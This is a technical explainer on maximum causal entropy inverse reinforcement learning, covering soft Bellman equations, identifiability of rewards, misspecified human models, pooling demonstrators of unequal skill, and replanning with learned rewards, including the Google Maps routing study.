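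We can solve it backwards from the last step. There, the policy in state s maximises Σ π(a | s) (r(s, a) − ln π(a | s)), with probabilities that add up to 1. Setting the derivatives to zero makes π(a | s) proportional to exp(r(s, a)), and substituting this back gives a maximum of ln Σ exp(r(s, a)). One step earlier the problem is the same, except that each action also leads to a future, whose value is the average of that maximum over the possible next states. Repeating the argument gives three equations that hold at every step:

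Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

The first two are the *soft Bellman equations*. They set V to a "soft maximum" of the Q-values, while the ordinary Bellman equation sets it to the largest Q-value. Gleave and Toyer obtain the same equations by differentiating the Lagrangian for all steps together.

In the gamble, both actions have a Q-value of 1, so each has probability 0.5. In the 2008 formula, an action's value is instead r(s, a) + ln Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′)), which applies the soft maximum to outcomes as well as actions. The causal model applies the soft maximum only to actions, which the person chooses, and takes the expected value over outcomes.

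| | 2008 formula | Causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the gamble | 1.43 | 1 |
| Probability of gambling | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| Share of gambles won | 88% | 50% |
| Safe reward inferred from an indifferent person | 1.43 | 1 |

The equations also work when there is no last step, as long as γ is below 1. For the cup, with rewards of 0 and 1, γ = 0.5 and a success rate of 0.6 as before, V is 1.80 for the table and 3.05 for the shelf. When the cup is on the table, the Q-value of carrying it is 0.375 higher than that of leaving it there, so the person carries it with probability 0.59.

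An *inverse temperature*, β, sets how reliably the person picks the better action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) defines the soft value as V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ(s, a)), with π(a | s) proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). At β = 5, a person who wants the cup on the shelf carries it with probability 0.87, and as β grows the behaviour approaches the optimal policy. The same paper describes a baseline for several demonstrators who share one reward but differ in skill. The baseline assigns each demonstrator a β in advance and fits only the reward.

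Fitting the weights works as before, except that the backward pass now solves the soft Bellman equations. Luck can still distort the observed feature counts. If the gambler wins seven times out of ten, no policy can match her average pay of 1.2, because every policy has an expected pay of 1, and the weight on pay would grow without bound. Ziebart and colleagues' 2010 paper avoids this by using the known transition model to compute the demonstrator's counts as well as the policy's, so the fit depends on how often she gambled but not on how often she won.

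### When the two methods agree

If each action leads to a single next state, there is no average to take, and both methods assign the same values. With γ = 1, the probability of a trajectory is the product of its action probabilities,

Π exp(Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)) = exp(Σ (r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ))).

Every V except the first cancels, since the value after the final step is zero. This leaves exp(Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)) / exp(V(s₁)), which is the original MaxEnt IRL distribution with Z = exp(V(s₁)). The backward pass for the commuter's three routes was therefore a soft Bellman recursion without the logarithms. Her Z of 8.606 corresponds to a soft value of 2.15 at home.

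The flaw does not affect the taxi results, because Ziebart and colleagues modelled Pittsburgh's roads as deterministic. It matters more for later methods that infer rewards with neural networks. Gleave and Toyer note that guided cost learning, one of the best known, is based on the deterministic formula, and that many of the main results for adversarial IRL, another such method, hold only in deterministic environments.

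### A partner as part of the environment

From the demonstrator's point of view, a partner's move is much like a roll of the dice. The person acts, something happens that they didn't choose, and they see the result before acting again. If π_p(b | s, a) is the probability that the partner takes action b, the person faces the transition model

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ π_p(b | s, a) P(s′ | s, a, b),

where the sum runs over the partner's actions. The soft Bellman equations then apply unchanged.

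With the earlier robot, which opens the shelf's door at random on half of the steps, a carry succeeds with probability 0.3, and the person's probability of carrying the cup from the table falls from 0.59 to 0.56, although the reward is the same. This assumes that the person decides before seeing whether the door is open. If they can see it first, the door becomes part of the state, and they carry with probability 0.61 when it is open and 0.5 when it is shut. (Carrying always fails when the door is shut, but in this example there is no penalty for trying.) Inferring the reward therefore requires knowing what the person had seen at each decision as well as what the partner did.

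The method needs the partner's whole policy, not just a log of the partner's actions, because the person's Q-values depend on what the partner would have done in states the episode never reached. The person must also expect the partner to follow that policy. When the partner is the learner itself, the learner knows its own policy but the person may not, and wrongly assuming that the person does can cause errors in the inferred reward. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013), in *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, describe the method as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one, which here must be the partner.

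The 2010 paper tested what happens without that knowledge. Three simulated agents moved around a four-by-four grid, each with its own chance of completing a move and its own reward or penalty for sharing a square with each of the others. Sometimes a fleeing agent helped its pursuer corner the third agent so that the pursuer would leave it alone. The learner had to infer all three rewards and policies together. Maximising the agents' joint causal entropy guarantees a single best solution only if they all have the same reward. Ziebart and colleagues instead fitted one agent at a time, holding their current estimates of the other two fixed, and accepted that the result might not be optimal.

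The experiment used five trajectories of 40 steps for training and a sixth for testing, for each of six sets of parameters. The causal model predicted actions consistently better than the 2008 approach to random transitions. This is direct evidence for the change of entropy, but the experiment was small and the conditions were favourable, because the simulated agents planned with complete knowledge of one another's rewards and future policies. People working with an unfamiliar robot don't have that knowledge.

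Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) make a similar assumption in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, which covers populations so large that each member responds only to the overall distribution of states. They treat that distribution as known and constant, then infer one member's policy with causal entropy.

### The same equations in economics

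Economists had derived the soft Bellman equations two decades earlier, from different assumptions. Rawat and Rust explain the connection to *dynamic discrete choice* models, which economists use to infer preferences from sequences of decisions. In these models, each action has a reward of r(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a passing influence, such as a mood, that the person knows about but the observer can't see. The person always picks the action with the highest total value, so the choice looks random only to the observer.

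If the ε(a) are independent draws from a type 1 extreme value distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided, with scale σ, then the probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/σ), and the expected value of the best action is σ ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ). These are the soft Bellman equations with β = 1/σ. Rawat and Rust call the two models "nearly isomorphic".

The match depends on the hidden influences being independent from one step to the next, which Rawat and Rust describe as a restrictive assumption made for ease of computation. A sore back that stops someone from lifting the cup all week would violate it. A learner that doesn't account for the sore back would count each refusal that week as further evidence that the person doesn't want the cup on the shelf.

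Researchers in the two fields also interpret the entropy bonus differently. In the economic model, it equals the average hidden reward of the actions that the person picks. Gleave and Toyer use it to account for random mistakes, while Rawat and Rust question why anyone would value randomness for its own sake. Both accounts predict the same behaviour, so no record of choices can show which is right, but the difference matters when a learner acts on the person's behalf. With the safe action and the gamble both available, the soft value is 1.69, of which 0.69 is the bonus. If a robot removes the gamble, a person who was choosing according to her mood loses 0.69 on average, because she can no longer pick whichever option suits her that day, while a person who was choosing at random loses nothing.

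## What can demonstrations not reveal about the reward?

Suppose a learner watches someone long enough to know the exact probability of every action in every state. Suppose also that the person fits the causal entropy model perfectly, and that the learner knows the transition model, the discount factor and β. *Identifiability* is the question of whether this information determines the reward and, if not, which changes to the reward are consistent with it.

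### Shaping

Take any function h that gives each state a number, and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s),

where E averages over the possible next states. This change is called *shaping*, and it has no effect on behaviour. Along a trajectory, each step adds γh(s′), and the next step, once discounted, subtracts the same amount. Only −h(s₀) survives, where s₀ is the starting state. The person can't choose the starting state, so every policy's expected reward shifts by the same amount. The entropy bonus doesn't change at all, so the best policy is still the best.

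With rewards of 0 for the table and 1 for the shelf, the person in the cup example picks the better action with probability 0.59 in each state. If h is 2 for the shelf and 0 for the table, the shaped reward is 0.6 for each attempt to carry the cup to the shelf, −0.6 for each attempt to carry it back, and 0 for leaving it in either place. Someone with this reward gains from trying to carry the cup to the shelf, not from having it there, yet she behaves exactly like the person who wants the cup on the shelf.

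A more extreme choice is to set h equal to the soft value V. Since r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] is the Q-value, the shaped reward is Q(s, a) − V(s), which equals log π(a|s) by the soft Bellman equations. The logarithm of the observed action probabilities is therefore always a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly, whatever the person wants. In the cup example, this reward is −0.52 for the more common action in each state and −0.90 for the rarer one. Every state has a soft value of zero under this reward, so a person who had it would have no reason to look ahead.

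Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that no other rewards fit the policy. With β = 1, every reward that fits is log π(a|s) plus a shaping term, which leaves one free number per state. The cup example has four rewards, one for each action in each state, but the policy supplies only two independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. Cao and colleagues attribute the ambiguity to the Q-value, which combines the immediate reward with the value of the future.

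This is still an improvement on perfectly optimal behaviour, which even a reward of zero everywhere can explain. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that if the causal entropy model is correct, any reward that fits the behaviour ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. A learner that acts in the same environment can therefore use log π as its reward without loss. If the transition model or the discount factor changes, the ranking may change too, which can make plans for new situations fail.

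### Strong preferences or careful choices?

So far the learner has known β. If it doesn't, the scale of the reward is also undetermined. With an inverse temperature, the MaxEnt IRL formula becomes

P(τ) = exp(βθ · f(τ)) / Z,

and, as Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, writes it out, β and θ enter only as a product. The commuter's fitted weight of 0.83 assumed β = 1. A weight of 0.415 with β = 2 predicts the same choices on every trip. She may like highways a good deal and choose rather carelessly, or like them half as much and choose more carefully. The causal model has the same problem: doubling the reward doubles every Q-value, and halving β cancels the change.

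Demonstrations do reveal the ratios between weights, because β cancels when one weight is divided by another. That is why Ziebart and colleagues could convert the taxi drivers' weights into seconds. The scale of the weights matters when the learner compares the reward with something outside the model. Suppose a driverless taxi must weigh the commuter's liking for highways against a fuel cost of 0.6 per highway segment, in the same units as her reward. It should take the highway if her weight is 0.83 but not if it is 0.415. The unknown scale also makes it hard to compare how much two people want something.

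Lerner lets β vary from state to state, because people handle some situations better than others. With a single demonstrator, this makes the ambiguity worse, because if a state has little influence on her choices, she may not care about it or she may choose badly there. Lerner proposes to separate these explanations by observing several people who share a reward, but did not run the main experiments. Even with several people, doubling the shared reward and halving everyone's β would leave the predicted choices unchanged.

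### Facts that narrow the set

Extra information can rule out some of the rewards that fit the demonstrations. The table of predictions shows how often the person would carry the cup from the table under each of three rewards for it. All three rewards give the same prediction in the original environment, where a carry succeeds with probability 0.6.

| Reward | Original environment | Carry succeeds with probability 0.3 | Last step before a deadline |
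|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each step on the shelf | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| ±0.6 for each attempt to carry | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| log π | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

**Known features.** If the learner knows that the reward depends only on where the cup is, carrying and leaving must earn the same in each state, which rules out the last two rewards listed in the table. That leaves only rewards that make the shelf better than the table by exactly 1, such as 0 and 1 or −5 and −4. Rewards of 0 and 100 also explained the perfect demonstrator, but they don't fit this one, because someone with those rewards would almost never leave the cup on the table. So if the learner also knows β, it can infer how strongly she prefers the shelf from how inconsistently she chooses it.

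The assumption is partly testable. If she carried the cup from the table with probability 0.59 but left it on the shelf with probability 0.9, no reward based only on the cup's location would fit. Even a correct assumption may not be enough to identify the reward. Suppose every action in a morning state leads to an evening state, and every action in an evening state leads to a morning one. Adding 1 to the reward of every morning state and subtracting 1/γ from that of every evening state doesn't change her behaviour. She never chooses between morning and evening, so her choices can't reveal which she prefers. Cao and colleagues give the exact conditions under which a reward that depends only on the state is determined up to a constant.

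**An action of known reward.** If the learner knows the reward of one action, a₀, in every state, it can solve for the missing number v(s) in each state:

v(s) − γE[v(s′)] = r(s, a₀) − log π(a₀|s),

where E averages over the states that a₀ can lead to. There is one equation for each unknown, and γ below 1 guarantees a single solution. If the learner knows that leaving the cup earns 0 on the table and 1 on the shelf, it gets v = 1.80 and 3.05, which are the true soft values, and then recovers the reward for carrying exactly. But the answer is only as good as the assumption. If the learner wrongly assumes that leaving the cup earns 0 in both places, the same calculation gives the payments of 0.6 and −0.6 per attempt.

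Cao and colleagues prove that if a person has the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, their behaviour in both determines that reward up to a constant. The environments can differ in their transition model or their discount factor. In the cup example, a robot that controls the shelf's door could create the second environment itself by opening the door on only half of the steps. This lowers the success rate from 0.6 to 0.3, and the three rewards then predict different behaviour.

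*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains "sufficiently different" in terms of shaping. Two environments do not determine the reward if shaping it with one function in the first gives the same result as shaping it with another function in the second. For example, if the learner already knows a person's policy, watching that person start with the cup on the shelf adds no information.

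The theorem assumes exact probabilities. In practice, telling 0.56 from 0.59 takes a lot of data, since about 800 choices are needed just to reduce the standard error to half the gap. Cao and colleagues warn that estimation errors can grow when the learner solves for the reward, especially if the two environments are nearly alike.

Demonstrations can reveal more about the reward when there is a deadline. On the last step there is no future to consider, so the choice depends only on the immediate reward. The predictions range from 0.50 to 0.65, and behaviour on the step before shows how much better one state is than the other. Cao and colleagues prove this result more generally for tasks with a fixed end, provided that the reward stays the same over time, the learner knows what the final state is worth, and the person's actions are varied enough. None of these facts alone separates the scale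 of the reward from β.

### Can simplicity separate preferences from biases?

The results so far assume that the learner knows how the person turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward paired with a *planner*, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases, and the learner sees only the policy.

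Any policy can result from any reward, given the right planner. Someone who always moves the cup to the shelf may want it there and plan well, or she may want it on the table and always choose the worst action for that goal. Demonstrations in more environments don't help, because someone who plans this badly would still move the cup to the shelf in every kitchen. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a learner who assumes nothing about the planner can't rule out a regret of at least half the worst possible.

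The usual remedy in machine learning is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Their argument has two parts. They first show that some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. Every pair that fits must generate the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself, and a few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of these:

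- a reward of zero, with a planner that follows the policy whatever the reward is
- a reward for doing what the policy prescribes, with a planner that maximises the immediate reward
- a penalty for doing what the policy prescribes, with a planner that minimises the immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that a reasonable pair, one that people would accept as a description of someone's wants and biases, is more complex. It has to include how strongly each bias acts in each situation, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate and for wine. Judgements about what counts as irrational also differ between cultures, and even within one person over time, so the policy alone doesn't determine them. They present this claim about complexity as a conjecture, and most of the debate is about it.

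Critics reply that a reasonable pair may be complex and still be the simplest way to generate the policy. Human behaviour is very complex, and if people do have wants and plan around them, the shortest program for their behaviour might use the same parts. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer, because they are built on top of that program. Critics add that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, since a "law" that lists every event in history also explains them all, but few people accept that conclusion.

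Defenders answer that prediction can be enough for a physicist, but a learner that already predicts a person perfectly still has to separate her wants from her mistakes. A reasonable pair specifies both her behaviour and how far it falls short of her goals in every situation. Unless some short calculation can derive that shortfall from the behaviour, the pair must be longer than the policy. Nobody has found such a calculation, which is evidence for the conjecture but not a proof.

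A narrower result holds even if the critics' first reply is right. If a planner and a reward together fit the behavior, so do the reversed planner and reversed reward, and reversing both adds almost nothing to the program's length. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's reward from its opposite. In MaxEnt IRL, this is the same confusion between β and θ, but with negative values, since θ = −0.83 with β = −1 also predicts the commuter's choices. The method avoids this by assuming that β is positive, which means that people tend to choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because they can't be learned from observation alone. They think people must share many such assumptions, since people often agree about one another's wants and mistakes.

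### When the assumed planner is wrong

MaxEnt IRL assumes one specific planner, and real people don't match it. They may discount the future differently, dislike risk or overlook options. If the commuter doesn't know the highway exists, she will always take the local road. Fitting the model as if she had chosen among all three routes will push θ towards minus infinity, which would mean that she hates highways.

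Skalse and Abate study how far a person can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward is badly wrong. They call a model ε-robust to a particular departure if any reward that fits the person's actual behaviour is within a distance ε of the true one. They also require that the person never follows a policy the model rules out, and that the inferred reward is within ε of the true one when the model is correct. They conclude that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors" in the inferred reward.

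Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards by how differently they rank policies. For example, rewards of 0 for the table and 1 for the shelf give the same ranking as rewards of 0 and 100, despite the large numerical difference. Swapping rewards of 0 and 0.01 barely changes the numbers but reverses the ranking. Skalse and Abate therefore criticise a 2022 analysis by Hong and colleagues for using ordinary numerical distance. Hong and colleagues also assumed that only one reward fits the data best, which the shaping results contradict in most cases.

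A small error in the assumed discount factor can have a large effect. Suppose the person's γ is 0.5 but the learner assumes 0.6. The learner can add any shaping term computed with 0.6 to log π and still fit her choices perfectly. Under her own discount factor, however, the terms no longer cancel, and 0.1 × h is left over for every later state. If h is −20 for the shelf and 0 for the table, the leftover is a penalty of 2 for each later step the cup is on the shelf. The best policy for that reward, with γ = 0.5, takes the cup off the shelf and leaves it on the table.

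A mistake about γ does less harm when the features are known. If the learner is told that only the cup's location matters, the same mistake leads it to infer that the shelf is better than the table by 0.79 instead of 1, so it still ranks the shelf higher. A guarantee has to cover cases like the example with h = −20, but good features would rule that case out.

Simulation results are less bleak. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues that used several models of human bias from psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. This is compatible with the theory, which concerns the worst case. Another option is to learn the planner from data, but Rohin Shah and colleagues found in 2019 that this was hard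 in practice. Skalse and Abate expect that no model of human behaviour will be completely accurate, so the practical question is how much error is acceptable for a given task.

### Pooling good and bad demonstrators

Differences in skill are a common reason the assumed planner is wrong. A learner may have data from many people who want the same thing but are not equally good at getting it. The MaxEnt baseline in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* can fail on such data, even with a separate β for each person.

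The paper's proof uses a single choice between two actions. Suppose one person picks the better action 90 per cent of the time, while two others always pick the worse one. If all three have β = 1 and supply equal amounts of data, the better action accounts for 30 per cent of the choices. The fitted reward is then lower for the better action than for the worse one, by ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. More data from the same three people would not change this.

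Giving the unskilled pair a smaller β would reduce their influence, but enough people like them could still outweigh the skilled person. If each unskilled person had β = 0.01, 125 of them would be enough to make the better action look worse by at least 0.5. The baseline allows only positive values of β, so it always treats a frequent choice as evidence of a preference.

The paper's alternative starts from a declared limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy, and keeps only the rewards under which everyone stays within their limit. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the skilled person's limit is 0.1 and the others' limit is 1. The skilled person's limit rules out any reward that makes the better action worse by more than about 0.11. The other two people's limits rule out nothing, so adding more people like them does no harm. The learner still has to choose among the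 remaining rewards, and in the paper it chooses the one that most favours the demonstrators' average behaviour over a policy known to be poor.

The experiments used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts. Each demonstrator took the best route it could using only the portals it knew. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew a single, different portal. The scores below, where lower is better, show how far the truly optimal policy falls short of the best possible under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

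| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing skill | MaxEnt | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Increasing skill | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| One portal each | MaxEnt | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |

When each demonstrator knew one portal, the group knew them all, but 19 of the 20 demonstrators walked past each portal. The MaxEnt baseline learned almost nothing from the additional people. In a similar test with a small language model, five demonstrators each used one of five arithmetic tools correctly and called the other four incorrectly. The MaxEnt model preferred a fully correct answer to a nearly correct one only 32 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing, while the feasible-set method did so 70 per cent of the time.

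The comparison favours the new method in some respects. The grid experiments set β to 1 for every demonstrator, so they don't show how well MaxEnt would do with β fitted to each person's skill. The feasible-set method also needs limits on each person's shortfall, which is measured under the unknown reward. If these limits are unknown, the paper suggests starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the results.

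## How is a learned reward used to plan again, and when does the plan fail?

*Replanning* means computing a new policy from the learned reward, either for a new situation or because the reward has changed. It uses ordinary planning methods, but rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well can lead to different actions once the environment changes.

### From a reward to a plan

Suppose a learner has watched the person with the cup and inferred rewards of 0 for the table and 1 for the shelf. A robot now takes over. Its grip is better than hers, so a carry succeeds with probability 0.9 instead of 0.6. The learner keeps the reward, swaps in the new transition model and solves for a policy. One way to do this is *policy iteration*, which Rawat and Rust describe:

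1. Start with any policy, such as never touching the cup. With γ = 0.5, the table is then worth 0 and the shelf 2.
2. Use these values to compare actions. From the table, carrying is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.9 and leaving is worth 0. On the shelf, carrying is worth 1.1 and leaving is worth 2. The improved policy carries the cup to the shelf and leaves it there.
3. Compute the values of the improved policy. The table is now worth 0.95.
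4. Compare the actions again. From the table, carrying still wins, by 0.95 to 0.47, and on the shelf leaving still wins. The policy has stopped changing, so it is optimal.

The learner could instead solve the soft Bellman equations for the new environment. With β = 1, the resulting policy carries the cup from the table with probability 0.62. When the cup is on the shelf, the policy tries to take it off again on 38 per cent of steps. Starting from the table, this policy earns 0.58, compared with 0.95 for the best policy.

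The soft policy is better for predicting what a person would do in the new environment. When a robot acts on her behalf, the best policy makes more sense if her lapses were mistakes. If they came from passing moods that the learner can't see, randomising still doesn't help, because the robot's random choices won't coincide with her moods. The soft policy also depends on the scale of the reward, which demonstrations don't determine. Doubling both rewards raises the probability of carrying from 0.62 to 0.72 but doesn't change the best policy.

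### Where there is nothing to copy

A simpler approach, behavioural cloning, skips the reward and copies the demonstrator's action probabilities. This works only in situations that resemble the demonstrations. Suppose the commuter changes jobs, and two routes lead to her new office, one with a single highway segment and one with three. Her old turns can't be copied at junctions she never used, but her fitted weight of 0.83 per highway segment still applies, and it gives a probability of 0.84 that she will take the route with three.

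Economists infer preferences for the same reason. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so there is little past data for predicting the effect of a lower one. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study by Gillingham and colleagues that inferred car owners' preferences under the high tax, then computed how they would behave under other tax rates. It found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

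A reward can also be much more compact than a policy. On a road map, the best turn at a junction depends on the destination, so a table of policies for S places and A actions needs S × S × A entries. A table of rewards needs only S × A, because a new destination changes where the trip ends but not the reward for each road.

### Google Maps

This saving matters on a map as large as the one in Barnes and colleagues (2024), *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, which has 200 million road segments. Their system computes the reward of every segment in advance and stores the results. When someone asks for directions, a fast search finds the route with the highest total reward, which is also the most probable route under the original MaxEnt distribution.

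Barnes and colleagues fitted the reward to 110 million trips and kept another 10 million for validation, all from a two-week period. Nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters are adjustments for individual road segments, which are added to the output of a small neural network. Their training algorithm uses a soft policy for the first few decisions of a trip and assumes the best route after that. When the soft policy covered the first ten decisions, the algorithm trained 70 per cent faster than MaxEnt IRL.

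The main measure was the share of trips on which the recommended route matched the driver's route exactly. Worldwide, the match rate for driving was 49.6 per cent, up from 42.8 per cent for a baseline that combined travel time with hand-tuned penalties for manoeuvres such as U-turns. This is the 16 per cent relative improvement in the paper's headline. The 24 per cent figure is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, for which no worldwide data was available.

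A comparison in nine cities shows where the gains came from:

| Method for driving routes | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% |
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| MaxEnt IRL, linear reward | 45.2% |
| MaxEnt IRL, full reward model | 50.1% |
| New algorithm, full reward model | 50.3% |

The richer reward model added about five percentage points to MaxEnt IRL, and the new algorithm added only 0.2 points. The 0.2-point gain may be due to chance (p = 0.051, and p = 0.122 for the corresponding gain on two-wheelers).

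These results are good evidence that a learned reward works for new trips on familiar roads, but weaker evidence that it works on new roads. When Barnes and colleagues tested one region's model on another region, its performance dropped. The adjustments to individual segments can't help on a road that wasn't in the training data.

Some of those adjustments also don't reflect preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment. This improved the directions, but only because the reward cancelled the map's error. If someone corrected the map but kept the reward, the planner would start sending drivers out of their way to pass through the gate.

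A soft planner can also fail on a road network. Suppose a junction has two loops that each return to it with a reward of −0.5. Each extra lap multiplies a route's weight by 0.61 but doubles the number of routes, so their combined weight grows by a factor of 1.21 per lap and the total over all routes is infinite. Barnes and colleagues prove that in such cases the soft policy never reaches the destination. With a reward of −1 per lap, the factor is 0.74 and the total is finite. Adding side streets can therefore make a soft planner fail even if the reward hasn't changed, whereas the best route still includes no laps.

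### Planning for the mean reward

MaxEnt IRL returns a single set of reward weights θ, but the learner may be unsure of them and assign a probability b(θ) to each possible set. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in some circumstances the learner should plan using the mean of θ under b.

The result applies to a robot that first learns from a person and then acts alone. In this second phase nobody else acts, and the robot receives no further evidence about the reward. If the reward is linear in θ, the expected reward of a policy π is

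Σ b(θ) θ · μ(π) = θ̄ · μ(π),

where θ̄ is the mean. The feature counts μ(π) come out of the sum because they depend on what the robot does and not on what the person wants. The policy that is best for θ̄ is therefore best on average over everything the robot considers possible. If the reward is not linear in θ, the robot has to average the rewards instead of the weights.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, with θ anywhere between 0 and 1. The person makes two items, and the robot assumes that she makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips otherwise. She makes two staples. If every value of θ was equally likely at the start, the mean of θ is now 1/6. The robot can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each, which are worth 75, 15 and 50 at that mean, so it makes 90 staples. If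 she had made one of each, the mean would have been 1/2, and 50 of each would have been best.

Planning with the mean reward can lead to a different action from planning with the most probable reward. Suppose a learner is 60 per cent sure that moving the cup to the shelf has a reward of 1 for the person, and 40 per cent sure that it has a reward of −3 because the shelf is unsteady. If the learner plans with the most probable reward, it will move the cup. But the mean reward is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the learner should leave the cup alone.

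If the robot can ask her first, the theorem no longer applies. Asking and then doing what she wants yields an average reward of 0.6, minus the penalty for asking, while planning for the mean yields 0. A robot that always plans for its current mean will never choose to ask, because it assigns no value to the answer.

### The door moves

The mean's accuracy depends on the probabilities used to compute it, and demonstrations can't supply all of them. Suppose a person chooses between action a, which leads to room A, and action b, which leads to room B. The reward is 0 on leaving room A and 1 on leaving room B, with no discounting. A learner infers a shaped reward that adds 2 to action a and subtracts 2 on leaving room A. The original and shaped rewards give the same totals, so they explain her behaviour equally well.

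Then someone moves a door, and action a now leads to room C, where the reward on leaving is 0.

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before: a, then leave A | 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Before: b, then leave B | 1 | 1 |
| After: a, then leave C | 0 | 2 |
| After: b, then leave B | 1 | 1 |

The planner now chooses a and loses 1. The bonus of 2 was harmless when the penalty in room A always followed it, but the new route collects the bonus and avoids the penalty. A soft planner does only a little better, choosing the worse room with probability 0.73. Copying the demonstrator's policy would have worked well here, because the demonstrator chose b with probability 0.73 and b is still the right action.

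A learner might not arrive at this reward, but the usual fitting procedure doesn't reliably find the true one either. Suppose each action and each exit has its own weight, and gradient ascent starts with all of them at zero. It gives weights of 0.25 to action b and to leaving B, and −0.25 to action a and to leaving A. With this reward, the planner still picks b after the door moves. But if the doors swap, so that a leads to B and b leads to A, both actions score 0 and the planner has no basis for choosing between them. The copied policy does worse, going to the wrong room 73 per cent of the time.

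Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward ε-transferable to a set of transition models if planning with it loses at most ε of the true reward under any of them. Planning with the shaped reward loses no true reward with the original doors, but it loses 1 after the first door moves.

If the learner knows that only the exits carry rewards, it can rule out the bonus, which solves the problem. Otherwise, it needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing methods into three groups: those that pick any reward that fits, those that minimise the worst possible regret, and those that minimise the average regret.

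In the doors example, let k be the unknown bonus. If k could be any number, both actions have unlimited worst-case regret, so the second rule needs a bounded range. If k lies between −2 and 2, the worst-case regret is 3 for a and 1 for b, so the second rule picks b. The average rule also picks b if all values in this range are equally likely, because the mean bonus is 0. If the range is instead 0 to 4, the mean is 2 and the average rule picks a.

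Lazzati and Metelli show that treating every reward between −1 and 1 as equally likely, though it looks natural, makes some policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any demonstrations. They construct a set of rewards without this bias and give a formula for the mean of those that fit the behaviour. This makes the rule less arbitrary, but the learner still has no evidence about k. To get some, it has to watch the person choose after a door has moved. Someone with the true reward would then pick b with probability 0.73, compared with 0.27 for someone with the shaped reward.

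### Tests in new environments

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to vary the environment during learning. They generated random decision problems with 20 states and five actions. A simulated demonstrator that followed the causal entropy model exactly supplied 100 trajectories. Some methods learned from trajectories in ten environments with different transition models, and others from trajectories in only one. The researchers then tested the results in 1,000 new environments.

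The table gives the worst regret in those environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. In the "evenly varied" sets, all ten training environments differed from one another by about the same amount. In the "unevenly varied" sets, some were nearly alike and others were distinct from the rest.

| What the method learned | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
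| Copied policy, from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Copied policy, from varied environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Reward, from ten environments in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, from environments the learner chose | 2.86 | 12.63 |

With demonstrations from a single environment, learning a reward worked less well than copying the policy, as in the first example with the moved door. Demonstrations from ten evenly varied environments cut the regret by more than 80 per cent. Much of this improvement came from the variety, since a single copied policy also did fairly well when trained on varied environments. In the unevenly varied sets, rotating through the environments was hardly better than copying from one of them, and the learner had to choose which environments to watch demonstrations in.

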